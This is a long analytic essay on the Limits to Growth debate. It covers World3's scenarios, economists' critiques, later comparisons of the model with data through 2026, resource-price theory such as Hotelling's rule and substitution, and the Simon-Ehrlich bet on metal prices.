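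To stabilise the simulated world, the modellers set births equal to deaths and investment equal to depreciation. Holding only population constant did not work, because industry kept growing until it depleted the resources, and holding capital constant as well only postponed a shortage. The run stayed stable when the modellers also cut resource use and pollution per unit of output to a quarter, protected the soil, made machinery last longer, and shifted spending towards food and services. Average income was about $1,800 a year, roughly the European level of the time and three times the world average.

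The stable runs also depended on technology. In addition, the modellers assumed a social change at least as improbable as any of the technical ones, and they called its sudden introduction unrealistic. In a milder version, couples have perfect birth control and want two children on average. If the world adopts those policies in 2000 instead of 1975, it uses about as much of the resource stock during the 25-year delay as it would have used in 125 years if it had started in 1975.

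### Single improvements and continuing progress

World3 has no general variable for technology. Instead, the modellers changed particular numbers in the equations, usually in 1975, and left them at the new level. Each improvement in resources and pollution therefore happens only once. Recycling, for instance, cuts the new material needed per unit of output to a quarter. The standard run does include some technical progress in farming, since its equations cover the high-yield grains of the Green Revolution, and yields can reach seven times their 1900 level in the pollution-control run.

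The exponential formula, t = ln(1 + r·s) / r, shows how much this matters. Take the book's stock of 250 years of 1970 use and let output grow at 4 percent a year:

- With no improvement, the stock lasts ln(11) / 0.04, or about 60 years.
- Doubling the stock extends this to ln(21) / 0.04, or about 76 years.
- A single cut in use per unit of output to a quarter has the same effect as four times the stock. It gives ln(41) / 0.04, or about 93 years.
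- If use per unit of output falls by 2 percent every year, total use grows at only 2 percent. The stock lasts ln(6) / 0.02, or about 90 years.
- If use per unit of output falls by 5 percent every year, total use shrinks by 1 percent a year. All future use then adds up to 100 years' worth at the 1970 rate, and 150 years' worth is never used.

The book's single cut was therefore quite generous, since it delays depletion about as long as a steady 2 percent yearly fall in resource use per unit of output. The result changes completely only when use per unit of output falls faster than output grows. In this example, the stock lasts forever if use per unit falls by at least about 4.4 percent a year.

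That rate would be hard to sustain, because after a century at 5 percent, a unit of output would need less than 1 percent of the material it needed in 1970. No steel mill could cut its use of ore that far and still make the same steel, but an economy can come closer by producing more services and fewer heavy goods. Slower growth in output would also lower the rate needed. The calculation is more favorable to growth than World3 in one respect, because it leaves out the rising cost of extraction, which ends growth in the model before the stock is gone.

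### The dispute over data

Nordhaus first attacked Forrester's book in "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data" (1973), where he complained that Forrester had made up the relationships between variables instead of estimating them from statistics. Bardi, who defends the MIT work, thinks Nordhaus was also aiming at *The Limits to Growth*. In a long reply, Forrester and two colleagues argued that Nordhaus had compared single relationships in the model with historical figures in which several influences had changed at once. Nordhaus still gave the MIT researchers some credit. He told Oltmans, in an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento* (1975), that their real contribution was trying to make the problem explicit and quantitative.

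The complaint applies less to World3, whose builders used data where they had them. Meadows and colleagues published their full technical report two years after the book, too late for the first reviewers. In 1992 Nordhaus called the original model extremely carefully documented and allowed that its builders seemed to have fitted some equations, such as the one for population, to available data. He still objected that they had not used statistical methods to estimate the equations for people's behaviour.

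The modellers answered that exact numbers mattered less than feedback loops. In their view, the loops determine whether a system grows, oscillates or collapses, and the numbers mostly determine when. Nordhaus disputed this with a tiny model of a population whose birth rate rises with income. Depending on the values he chose, output grew steadily, rose and fell in a regular cycle, or fluctuated chaotically. But in the steady-growth case he had set the term for diminishing returns to zero, which removed the limit. Both of his examples with the limit in place fluctuated. The exercise is good evidence against precise long-range forecasts and weaker evidence against the claim that growth towards a limit tends to be unstable.

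Allen (1975), in the RAND critique *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated their model's value for policymaking. Fifty years after the book, Dennis Meadows said in an interview published by Usable Buildings that accuracy was not really the issue, because the team had wanted to give people a framework for thinking about their options. This is a reasonable aim, but more modest than the 1972 claim that, without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century".

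### The dispute over technical progress

Researchers at the University of Sussex published the best-known early critique, *Models of Doom* (Cole and colleagues, 1973). They reran the MIT models with technical progress every year in sectors where the original runs allowed at most one improvement, and found that this could keep postponing the collapse. According to *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025), they held that enough technical and social progress can overcome natural limits, or at least keep delaying them.

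The modellers replied in the same volume. *The Limits to Growth* had already given their main reasons for doubting that technology could sustain growth. One was that the cost of progress rises steeply as the easy improvements run out. At one sugar-processing plant, removing all the organic waste from the water would cost 100 times as much as removing 30 percent. In one American city, cutting sulphur dioxide by 42 percent and particulates by 66 percent would cost $7.5 million. Raising those cuts to 48 and 69 percent would cost $26 million. Meadows and colleagues also argued that political and social institutions change slowly, and almost never before the need arises.

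These figures apply to a factory that keeps its process and tries to clean up the last of its waste. They are less relevant when manufacturers replace the process itself, as makers of thermometers and batteries did with mercury. The point about delay is harder to answer, because even a cheap replacement takes years to spread. A fair test would assume that technology keeps improving, but at a cost and after a delay. The Sussex reruns show that the collapse depends on assumptions about progress, but they don't show how fast progress will be.

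### Nordhaus's second model

In *Lethal Model 2*, Nordhaus tried to find out how much progress would be enough. He was reviewing *Beyond the Limits* (1992), in which three of the original authors updated the book, and he thought the new model almost identical to the old one. To make the argument easier to follow, he replaced World3 with a few equations in which output depends on labour, capital, land, resources and technology. Growth in output per person, g, is then:

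g = h / (1 − δ) − [1 − ω / (1 − δ)]·n − λμ / (1 − δ)

The first term is the gain from technical progress at rate h. The second is the loss from crowding a workforce that grows at rate n onto a fixed amount of land. The third is the loss from using up a share μ of the remaining resources each year. The other letters are the shares of labour (ω = 0.6), capital (δ = 0.2) and resources (λ = 0.1) in the economy.

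In the formula, if population grows by 1 percent a year, resources are depleted at 0.5 percent a year and there is no technical progress, output per person falls by about 0.3 percent a year. Technical progress of more than 0.25 percent a year turns the decline into growth. Nordhaus put the historical rate in developed countries at 1 to 2 percent, four to eight times that threshold.

This is the strongest reply to the 1972 runs, but it assumes that people can replace scarce materials with other materials or with capital. Nordhaus's formula lets capital and labour make up for ever smaller amounts of resources. He shows that if an essential resource has no adequate substitute, and technology does not reduce the amount needed, output must eventually shrink along with the supply. He therefore concluded that theory could not settle the argument. Only evidence can show how easily people can replace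 scarce resources, and a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it".

Nordhaus's equations also leave out the delays. Without technical progress, living standards in them decline slowly, taking more than two centuries to halve, with no overshoot or sudden collapse. In a footnote, he says he has mostly ignored overshoot, and that a model as large as World3 could be expected to oscillate. He therefore answers the claim that resources must end growth without testing whether a fast-growing economy would respond in time.

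Nor does general technical progress deal with every kind of pollution. Suppose each unit of output releases an amount ν of a pollutant, nature removes a fraction α of the accumulated stock each year, and disaster follows if the stock passes P*. The highest output the world can sustain is then:

Y* = αP* / ν

Better technology raises this ceiling only if it reduces pollution per unit of output or speeds up removal. Nordhaus gives the example of carbon dioxide. If doubling its concentration were catastrophic, sustainable emissions would be about 7.5 billion tons of carbon a year, a quarter above the level of the early 1990s. Without cleaner technology, world output could then grow only slightly more. He adds that nobody had shown these premises to be realistic. But the example has the same form as the pollution collapse in the doubled-resources run and shows that such a collapse is possible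 in principle.

### Prices and the stabilised world

Many economists thought World3's central mistake was its lack of a price variable. Four years after the book, Resources' *Limits to the Growth Debate* called the study "defective in its neglect of prices as an allocator of scarce resources". Meadows and colleagues mention rising resource prices when they describe the standard run, but in the equations scarcity draws capital into mining directly. This is defensible as a simplification, since prices convey information about scarcity and a model can represent the effects of scarcity without them. William Behrens's separate model of chromium, which includes price, also ends with mining in decline.

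But World3 also omits part of the response to scarcity. In the model, resource use per person depends on how rich people are, regardless of how scarce the resource is. When copper becomes expensive, manufacturers look for ways to use less of it, but World3 includes this only if the modellers lower the figure for resource use by hand.

The stabilised scenario also caused a dispute. *Beyond the Limits* proposed an average industrial output of $350 per person a year and compared the result to European living standards in 1990. Nordhaus read the figure as total income and said it would reduce everyone to the living standard of Somalia or Chad. Dennis Meadows told him the figure meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars, not total income. Nordhaus estimated that the correction raised income to about $1,900 in 1990 dollars, still only about a tenth of the average in rich countries.

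Robert Stavins, one of two economists who commented on the paper when it was published, agreed with Nordhaus about minerals but thought overshoot and collapse made sense for some animal species. These species cannot recover once their numbers fall below a critical level, because too few animals find mates to make up for losses to predators and disease. Hunters wiped out the passenger pigeon without having to shoot every bird. Stavins blamed poor incentives and poor information more than physical scarcity, since anyone may be free to catch a whale, while minerals have owners and prices.

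Martin Weitzman thought Nordhaus's conclusions were reasonable, but warned that spending on pollution control could understate how much environmental damage slows growth. Under some assumptions, the true drag would be two or three times the spending. Nordhaus had estimated that resource and environmental constraints together would reduce growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year until the middle of the twenty-first century. Weitzman's best guess was similar, but he was less certain. Nineteenth-century economists had expected growth to end for lack of land, and he wondered whether his own generation might be making the opposite mistake by trusting technology to sustain growth.

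## World3 compared with the data since 1972

By the 2000s, researchers could compare the curves in the 1972 book with thirty years of real data. The modellers had fitted World3 to the years 1900 to 1970, so the later data were a fair test.

### Turner's comparisons

Turner made the first full comparison in 2008. He used eight variables and three of the 1972 runs: the standard run, the stabilised world, and comprehensive technology, which combines all the technical improvements.

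He compared each curve with the data in 2000, both in its level and in its rate of change, and counted a level within 20 percent or a rate within 50 percent as agreement. He also calculated an average error for the whole period, the normalised root mean square deviation:

NRMSD = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data

This average can hide a turning point. If a real quantity goes 100, 110, 120, 130 and a model gives 100, 110, 120, 115, the only error is 15 at the last date, so the NRMSD is 7.5 / 115, or 6.5 percent. The NRMSD is this low even though the model has started to collapse, the real quantity is still growing, and the model's rate of change at the last date is off by 150 percent.

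The table shows how far each run was from the data in 2000. A plus sign means the model's figure was too high, and a range means Turner used more than one set of data.

| Variable | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Services per head | −5% to +30% | +35% to +80% | +45% to +90% |
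| Food per head | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per head | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | 0% to +30% | −10% to +20% |

The standard run matched the data well, especially on industrial output, food and population. Its population figure for 2000 was more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the 1970 growth rate of about 2 percent a year, which would have been roughly a tenth too high. This was partly luck, because World3's birth and death rates were both too high and the errors cancelled out.

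The poor fit of the other two runs is less informative than it looks, because both assume large changes from 1975 that nobody made. Turner acknowledged that his comparison was "as much a test of the scenarios as it is of the model". He also left out the doubled-resources run, which assumes no changes in policy.

Resources were the weak point. Turner treated metals as practically unlimited and put the original stock of fossil and nuclear energy at between 60,000 and 150,000 exajoules, of which people had used between 10,000 and 20,000. On those estimates, 76 to 91 percent remained in 2000. The stock fell about two to five times as fast in the standard run as in the real world. Since depletion causes the collapse in that run, this error matters more than the good match on food. Turner calculated that even on the low estimate, extraction would not take noticeably more capital until about 2030.

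Turner was more alarmed six years later. In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), he extended most of the data to 2010 and again found that the standard run fitted best. In that run, industrial output per head falls steeply from about 2015, death rates rise from 2020, and population falls by half a billion a decade from about 2030. Turner suggested that the financial crisis of 2008 might be the start of the collapse. But his industrial data stopped in 2007, so they couldn't show whether output had started to fall.

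Turner also looked for evidence of the mechanism. If an oilfield yields 20 units of energy for every unit spent on extraction, extraction takes 5 percent of the energy produced. Assuming that machinery needs about as much energy in one industry as in another, extraction also takes about 5 percent of capital. Estimates for oil ranged from 10 to 20 units, which gives a share of 5 to 10 percent. In World3, extraction takes a similar share of capital when half the resource is gone, and he thought the world had used about half its conventional oil.

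The data match World3, but only on the flat part of the curve. In the model, the share of capital used to obtain resources stays at 5 percent until half the stock is gone and reaches 50 percent when 30 percent is left. This steep rise, which causes the model's collapse, had not happened by 2014. Oil is also only one part of the model's resource stock, which includes every fuel and mineral.

When Turner reran the model with easier extraction, to represent progress in shale oil and similar sources, the collapse came one to two decades later and was steeper. He got a similar result when he repeated an early test in which critics changed three industrial parameters by 10 percent. Industrial output per head stayed level for decades before it fell. Turner took this as evidence that overshoot is a robust result, but it is also evidence that small errors in the inputs can move the date of collapse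 by decades.

In the blog post *Is global collapse imminent?*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2014) challenged readers to back Turner's date. He proposed as a test a fall of 5 percent or more in world industrial output per head in about 2015, followed by further sharp decline. No such fall occurred, and manufacturing output per head has since reached a record $1,936 in 2015 prices, according to a United Nations report cited in SUFE's *New Report Tracks Advances and Gaps in Industry-Related SDG 9 Targets*.

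### Herrington's four scenarios

Gaya Herrington made the next comparison in her Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), written under the name Branderhorst. She had noticed that none of World3's leading critics had published a comparison of its scenarios with recent data. She used World3-03, the 2004 revision of the model, and added the doubled-resources run to Turner's three. She also added two variables: human welfare, which she compared with the UN's Human Development Index, and the ecological footprint, an estimate of the productive land and sea that people's consumption requires. Turner supervised the thesis and she used his measures of error, so her work is not a fully independent check. She published it as an article, *Update to limits to growth*, in 2021.

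She reported that the comprehensive technology run was closest to the data, or tied for closest, on seven of the ten variables. The counts were six for the doubled-resources run, four for the standard run, which she had expected to fit best, and three for the stabilised world. On two variables, no run passed her test. When she repeated the exercise with the 1972 version of the model, the standard run was closest on three variables, compared with the six Turner had counted in 2014.

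These results are evidence against the collapse that Turner thought was starting. In the doubled-resources run, pollution causes the collapse. In the comprehensive technology run, the rising cost of technology causes a moderate decline but no collapse. Jørgen Randers, one of the original modellers, had conceded in 2000 that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and expected pollution to end growth instead.

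The four runs matched the levels in the data better than the trends. At the end of the data, food per head was falling and the death rate was rising slightly in all four runs, while in reality food per head was rising and the death rate was still falling. Real industrial output per head was also growing faster than in the standard run, where it was either falling or growing at a tenth of the real rate, depending on the data used.

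World3 has a single pollutant, which nobody can measure directly, so it must be compared with a proxy, a real quantity that stands in for it. The choice of proxy made a large difference. The model's pollution was about 59 percent too high and rising more than two and a half times too fast when compared with carbon dioxide, but 20 percent too low when compared with discarded plastic. Neither proxy tests the harm that pollution does. World3 assumes that pollution must reach 40 times its 1970 level before it shortens lives by 10 percent, so a match at two or three times the 1970 level is almost no evidence about the later damage.

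Branderhorst compared the fraction of the original resource stock that was left, and reported the same curve for the standard and doubled-resources runs. This is puzzling, because at equal use, the fraction should fall half as fast when the stock is twice as large. Whatever the reason, the comparison could not show which run fit the data better on resources, the only input that differs between them.

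The other variables couldn't separate them either, because a simulated world with twice the resources grows in the same way as one with the original amount until about half the stock is gone and extraction costs start to rise. Branderhorst found that the four runs separate clearly only after 2020 and warned that a few more years of data could make any of them the closest fit.

Her thesis also describes a 2015 study by Pasqualino and three colleagues, who adjusted World3 to match recent history. They concluded that people had invested more in pollution control, food productivity and services than the doubled-resources run assumes. If they are right, part of the gap between the model and the world exists because people adapted, much as the model's critics expected. Pasqualino and colleagues did not run their adjusted model into the future to see whether it still collapsed.

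### Refitting the model

In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, published online in 2023, Nebel, Kling and colleagues in Cologne used a program to adjust 35 of World3's parameters to match data on population, industry, food, pollution, resources, services, welfare and the ecological footprint. The program started with the doubled-resources run, tried a range of values for each parameter, kept whichever gave the smallest total error, and repeated the process.

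The total error fell 18 percent, from 0.332 in the standard run to 0.272 in the refitted model. The fit improved for industry, pollution and services but got worse for food and resources, and the error for human welfare doubled. The refitted model still overshoots and collapses because resources run short, and Nebel and colleagues date the collapse to between 2024 and 2030. Most peaks are higher than in the standard run and come a few years later. The exceptions are industrial output, which peaks slightly earlier, and pollution, whose peak moves back by about 50 years.

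This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a program that keeps only improvements will always end with a smaller error than it started with. Turner's 2008 comparison tested a forecast, because the modellers had fixed the standard run before the events. Nebel and colleagues used the last 50 years of data to choose the parameters, so the same data can't show whether the resulting model predicts anything. They could have fitted the model to the years up to 2000 and checked it against the next twenty, but did not.

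Some of the new values are also hard to believe. The share of people of working age in the labour force rises from 75 to 102 percent, which is impossible. The time needed to develop land for cities and industry falls from ten years to about six months, and the delay before pollution takes effect rises from 20 years to 116. Values like these probably compensate for faults elsewhere in the model.

The most important number is the original stock of resources, because it largely determines when the collapse begins. The refitting raised it by 30 percent. But the proxy for resources was the yearly growth in fossil fuel consumption, which shows how fast people burn fuel, not how much is left. When the researchers started from a doubled stock, the fit produced a value between those of the standard and doubled-resources runs, with a slightly smaller error than when they started from the standard figure.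 The data therefore do little to determine the size of the stock or when the collapse begins.

Nebel and colleagues admit much of this. They write that the timing of the peaks is unreliable and that a turning point in industrial output "is not yet visible". But they report that human welfare began to fall in 2019 and that the death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. Deaths also rise from about 2020 in the standard run, but the obvious cause of the actual rise that year was Covid-19, which World3 does not represent. World death rates fell again once the worst of the pandemic had passed.

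### The latest figures

The world has now entered the period when the standard run's turning points occur. Resilience, a website on sustainability, places them in the mid-2020s for industrial output and the mid-2030s for population.

Industrial output has not turned down. World manufacturing grew by 2.9 percent in 2024, according to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1* (Gweder and Silungwe, 2026), an IMF data brief covering 118 economies, reports growth of 0.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, or about 2 percent a year. World population is growing by a little under 1 percent a year, so output per head is still rising. Despite disrupted oil supply in 2026, the second quarter was the best for manufacturing since 2021, according to the business survey in S&P Global's *Global PMI shows sustained manufacturing growth surge, but future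 optimism fades* (2026). The survey also found that manufacturers were cutting jobs and had become less optimistic.

Food production and population have not started to fall either. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization put the 2025 cereal harvest at about 3 billion tons, a record. The UN's population division estimated the world population at about 8.2 billion in 2024 and expects it to keep growing into the 2080s, half a century after the peak in the standard run.

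Some writers nevertheless believe that the crisis is close. Bardi (2025), in *Are we on the Edge of Collapse?*, used the Cologne results to argue that the cliff is "right in front of us". Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a guest post on Bardi's website, instead looked for signs of limits in real trends. *Limits to Growth Update* explains that Warm used motor vehicle production as a proxy for industrial output and found that output per head was levelling off. Vehicles are easy to count but are a narrow proxy, because people may buy fewer cars if they live in cities, keep cars longer or already own one, while factories make more of other things.

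The best argument for this reading is that industrial output in the standard run grows more slowly before it falls, so slow growth now could mean that output is near its peak, and the record output of 2025 or 2026 could turn out to be the highest. The 1972 curves also matched the following thirty years better than most critics would have predicted. But growth would also slow, with no collapse to follow, if rich countries were buying more services and fewer goods, or if population growth were slowing. World3 differs from more ordinary forecasts in predicting a sharp fall. That prediction made the model famous, but it is still untested because nobody has yet observed such a fall. The one early date that a researcher drew from the model, 2015, was wrong.

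A recent review of post-growth research in *The Lancet Planetary Health* is sometimes cited as further support. According to ICREA's *50 years after the Limits to Growth report*, a summary by a Catalan research institution, the review found growing evidence that continuous growth is incompatible with "planetary wellbeing". This claim concerns damage to the environment and how to live well within its limits. It could be true even if World3's industrial collapse never came, so it can't confirm the standard run's dates.

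### What would settle it by 2035

The resource collapse should be unmistakable by about 2035 if it roughly follows the schedule in the standard run or the Cologne version. In Turner's run with easier extraction, output also falls rapidly from about 2030.

| Measure | What the resource collapse requires by 2035 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial output per head | Several years of decline, to well below the level of 2025 | A level above that of 2025 |
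| Share of the world's capital used to extract fuels and minerals | A steep rise, far above 10 percent | Little change |
| Food per head | A lasting worldwide fall | Steady or rising supply |
| Death rates at each age | A lasting rise | Steady or falling rates |
| Population | A peak caused by rising deaths | Continued growth, or a peak caused by fewer births |

A single bad year would not be enough to confirm the standard run, because industrial output fell in both the financial crisis and the pandemic and then recovered. The cause also matters, because a war could cut output and food supplies even if resources in the ground were plentiful. If output fell while extraction took no larger share of capital, the standard run would be right about the date but wrong about the cause. Death rates also have to be compared for people of the same age, since an ageing population has more deaths per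 thousand people even when everyone is living longer.

If most of the evidence fell in the right-hand column, both the standard run and the version that the Cologne group fitted to recent data would have failed. That evidence would not rule out the broader claim that growth must end before 2100, or the doubled-resources and comprehensive technology runs, whose declines may not come until the middle of the century. These tests are fair only if the modellers keep their parameters fixed from now on, because refitting World3 every ten years could always put the collapse a few years away.

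## How prices and substitution respond to scarcity

Many economists doubted the collapse that World3 projected because they expected rising prices to change how people produced and used materials long before anything ran out. If people expect a metal to become scarce, some owners hold back stocks to sell later and some buyers stock up early, which raises the price before any shortage. Users then waste less and recycle more, and some switch to other materials. Mining companies can afford to search for new deposits and mine poorer ore.

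The average price of molybdenum, a metal that strengthens steel, rose from about $7 a kilogram in 1976 to $51 in 1979, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013). Sales from a government stockpile had held the price down until the stockpile ran out in 1977. In response to the higher price, copper companies around the world installed equipment to recover the molybdenum in their ore, and steelmakers looked for cheaper alternatives such as vanadium. By 1982 the price had fallen to $9, though a recession and weaker demand for oilfield steel also pushed it down.

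When the price of a resource rises, people usually cut their use only a little at first. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use for each 1 percent change in price. Suppose the elasticity is −0.1 in the first year, when people still own the same machines, and −0.5 after ten years. Doubling the price would then cut use by 7 percent in the first year and by 29 percent after ten years.

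### Hotelling's rule

In 1931 the American economist Harold Hotelling worked out how fast the price of a finite resource should rise if its owners look ahead. A mine owner can extract a ton today and put the profit in the bank, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. If the profit on a ton grows more slowly than money in the bank, owners sell now, which lowers today's price and leaves less for later. If it grows faster, they wait. The price settles where they gain nothing by changing the date:

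p(t) − c(t) = [p(0) − c(0)]·e^(rt)

Here p is the price, c is the cost of extracting one more ton and r is the rate of interest. Nordhaus (1973) calls p − c the royalty. Under Hotelling's rule, the royalty rises at rate r, but the price need not rise at that rate.

A metal that sells for 100 and costs 80 to extract has a royalty of 20. If the interest rate is 5 percent and better technology lowers the extraction cost by 2 percent a year, the price falls for about seven years, returns to 100 after 13 and reaches about 134 after 30. A falling price is therefore compatible with the rule and doesn't prove that a resource is becoming more plentiful. In 1982 the economist Margaret Slade found U-shaped price paths of this kind for most of the metals and fuels she examined. But her data ended in the 1970s, and many of those prices fell again in the 1980s.

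Testing the rule itself requires knowing the royalty, which is hard to calculate because few companies publish what it costs them to extract one more ton. Robert Halvorsen and Tim Smith estimated the royalty for Canadian metal mining in 1991 and rejected the rule. Merton Miller and Charles Upton had found some support for the rule in 1985 by comparing the share prices of American oil and gas companies with the value of their reserves, though later data supported it less well.

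Measured prices have mostly not risen as a simple reading of the rule would suggest, for several likely reasons. Hotelling assumed a known stock, but companies keep adding to reserves, and each large discovery lowers the royalty that owners can expect. The royalty on many metals is also a small part of the price, so changes in energy costs, wages and mining methods hide it. Recessions and cartels move prices far more in a few years than 5 percent growth in a small royalty would. An owner who fears that a new government will seize the mine also has good reason to sell early, whatever the interest rate.

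### The backstop

Nordhaus added an upper limit to the price. He defined a backstop technology as, roughly, a substitute process with an infinite resource base. Nobody will pay more for oil than the backstop costs, so the price of oil can rise only to that level, when users switch. As Fouquet (2015), in *The allocation of energy resources in the very long run*, explains, the royalty in this model depends on the cost of the backstop, the interest rate and the date of the switch. With a constant extraction cost c, a backstop that costs b, and a switch in T years:

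royalty today = (b − c)·e^(−rT)

If the backstop costs 100, extraction costs 20, the interest rate is 5 percent and the switch is 50 years away, the royalty today is 6.6. If the switch is 100 years away, the royalty is 0.5. A low price can therefore mean that people expect a good substitute in time, even if the remaining stock is small.

This is reassuring only if the expectation is correct. If owners price a fuel on the assumption that a substitute will arrive and it doesn't, people will have used too much of the fuel too early. Nordhaus modelled four energy resources: petroleum, coal, natural gas and uranium-235. His backstop was breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use. More than fifty years later, breeders supply a tiny share of the world's energy. In a footnote, Nordhaus also considered a finite, essential resource with no backstop, in which case the end date T is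 "the time of extinction".

### When capital can replace a resource

Nordhaus's backstop replaces the resource completely. In 1974 Robert Solow, Joseph Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal studied how machines and buildings could gradually replace more of the resource. They asked whether consumption could last forever on a finite stock.

Their answers depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the resource becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital, and producers then use σ percent more capital per ton of resource, the elasticity is σ. A standard formula for output Y from capital K and a flow of resources R is:

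Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)R^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and the resource, is greater than 1, capital can produce some output without the resource, so running out reduces output but does not end it.

If σ is less than 1, each unit of resource can support only a limited amount of output, however much capital people build. With σ = 0.5 and a = 0.9, for example, the limit is ten units of output per unit of resource. A finite stock can then support only a finite total output over all future time, so consumption must eventually fall towards zero unless technology keeps raising the limit.

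If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = K^α·R^β, where α and β are the shares of capital and resources in the economy. Production then needs some of the resource, but any amount is enough if there is enough capital. Solow showed that if α is greater than β and capital never wears out, a constant population can keep consumption constant forever without technical progress. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, keeping output the same requires about 26 percent more capital each time resource use halves, so ten times the capital would make up for using a thousandth as much of the resource.

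Stiglitz added population growth at rate n and technical progress at rate λ. Consumption per person can then last if λ is greater than β·n, where β is the resource share of the economy. If that share is a tenth and population grows by 1 percent a year, progress of just over 0.1 percent a year is enough. Nordhaus's later reply to World3 uses the same reasoning and also assumes an elasticity of 1.

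Dasgupta and Heal showed that people may let consumption decline even when they could sustain it. If they value future welfare less simply because it is in the future, and technology doesn't improve, they consume more now and leave too little capital to keep consumption from eventually falling. Prices can therefore lead people to use a resource efficiently over time without protecting later generations.

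Ecological economists, above all Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly, rejected the idea that ever smaller amounts of material could support the same output. Better saws help a carpenter waste less timber, but a house still needs some minimum amount of it. Couix (2019), in *Natural Resources in the Theory of Production*, traces this dispute from the 1970s to the end of the 1990s and concludes that the assumption of unlimited resource productivity came from the way Solow and Stiglitz used models. Stiglitz replied in 1997 that economists intended these models for the next 50 or 60 years and that nobody should take their behaviour at infinity seriously. That is a good defence of using the models to judge twentieth-century forecasts, but with it Stiglitz gives up the claim that they prove growth can last forever.

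Whether a scarce material can be replaced depends on its use. Aluminium can replace copper in power lines, and glass fibre can replace it in telephone cables. But nothing can replace phosphorus as a plant nutrient, although farmers can waste less of it and some can be recovered from sewage.

### Simon's argument and the bet

Julian Simon argued more broadly in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that people usually want a material for the services it provides, such as copper for carrying telephone calls. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people have a reason to find more, use less or invent a replacement. Simon thought that these solutions usually left people better off than if the shortage had never occurred. The ultimate resource of his title is human imagination, which he thought increases with population.

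Simon's argument explains why dividing reserves by use fails to predict when a resource will run out. It does not guarantee that an invention will arrive before a shortage becomes serious. Simon inferred that one would from the long record of falling costs, though he admitted that he could lose a bet on prices.

Yale historian Paul Sabin told the public radio station WUTC (2014) that Simon's side of the debate never got as much notice as Ehrlich's, which seems to be why Simon proposed the bet. In *Social Science Quarterly*, Simon offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials not controlled by governments "will not rise in the long run". Ehrlich accepted with his colleagues John Harte and John Holdren, who helped him choose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

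According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), the bet put $200 on each metal in September 1980. If the basket's real price had risen after ten years, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it had fallen, Ehrlich would pay Simon. In *Better lucky than good*, Emmett and Grabowski (2022) treat Simon's side as a short sale, a bet that an asset's price will fall. Simon could win at most the value of the basket, but his possible loss had no limit.

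All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and in October 1990 Ehrlich posted a cheque for $576.07. The basket had probably lost a little over a third of its real value. The size of the cheque makes sense if Ehrlich paid in 1990 dollars, because consumer prices had risen by nearly 60 percent and $576 was worth about $360 in 1980 money. Reason and Our World in Data both take the cheque to mean that the basket lost more than half its real value, but the separate metals didn't fall far enough for that. Tin and tungsten would have lost only $400 together even if they had become worthless. Copper fell by about 24 percent, which adds $48, and nickel and chromium were only slightly cheaper.

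### Why each metal became cheaper

The causes of the price changes matter more than the size of the cheque, because only some of them support Simon's theory. The table's market prices and causes come from the U.S. Geological Survey, except for the share of substitution in tin. The real changes for copper, tin and ferrochromium are calculated from the Survey's yearly average prices and the American consumer price index.

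| Metal | Market price, 1980 and 1990 | Change after inflation | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | $8.46 and $3.86 a pound | −71% | Collapse of the price-support agreement, recession, substitution |
| Tungsten | $120–140 and, by late 1990, $31 per short ton unit | More than −60% | Recession, then Chinese exports |
| Copper | $1.01 and $1.23 a pound | −23% | Recession and excess mine capacity |
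| Nickel | Not comparable across the decade's pricing systems | Slightly lower | Recession, a price surge in 1987–88, then new supply |
| Chromium (as ferrochromium) | $972 and $1,017 a ton | −34%; slightly lower in other series | Excess capacity after a stainless steel boom |

Tin is the best example of substitution, but its price also reflects a failed cartel. From 1956 the International Tin Council, an organisation of producing and consuming countries, bought tin to support the price when it was low. It borrowed heavily to keep buying during the recession of the early 1980s and reached its credit limit in late 1985. The average price fell from $5.96 a pound in 1985 to $3.83 in 1986, so part of the high price of 1980 had been artificial. But the council ran out of money partly because aluminium and plastic were taking tin's market and Brazil had opened rich new deposits. The Christian Science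 Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut* reported that tin plate for cans fell from 45 percent of world tin use in the postwar years to 30 percent.

Substitution had much less to do with the fall in tungsten's price, although some toolmakers did switch to ceramics. Demand weakened in late 1981, and China was exporting growing quantities of ore and half-finished products at low prices. The U.S. Geological Survey attributes the final price drop, from 1988 to 1990, to Chinese oversupply at a time when Western consumption was strong.

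High copper prices in the late 1970s had encouraged companies to expand their mines, and the new capacity arrived just as the recession began in 1981. Prices stayed low for five years, which initially shut about a third of American production. *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet*, written by a metals trader for the Adam Smith Institute, instead attributes the low price to a new way of extracting copper, acid leaching. Leaching did become important, and by about 2010 it supplied 40 percent of the refined copper that the United States produced from ore. But the price history suggests that it mattered less to the bet, since copper fell to 66 cents in 1986 and had nearly doubled by 1990.

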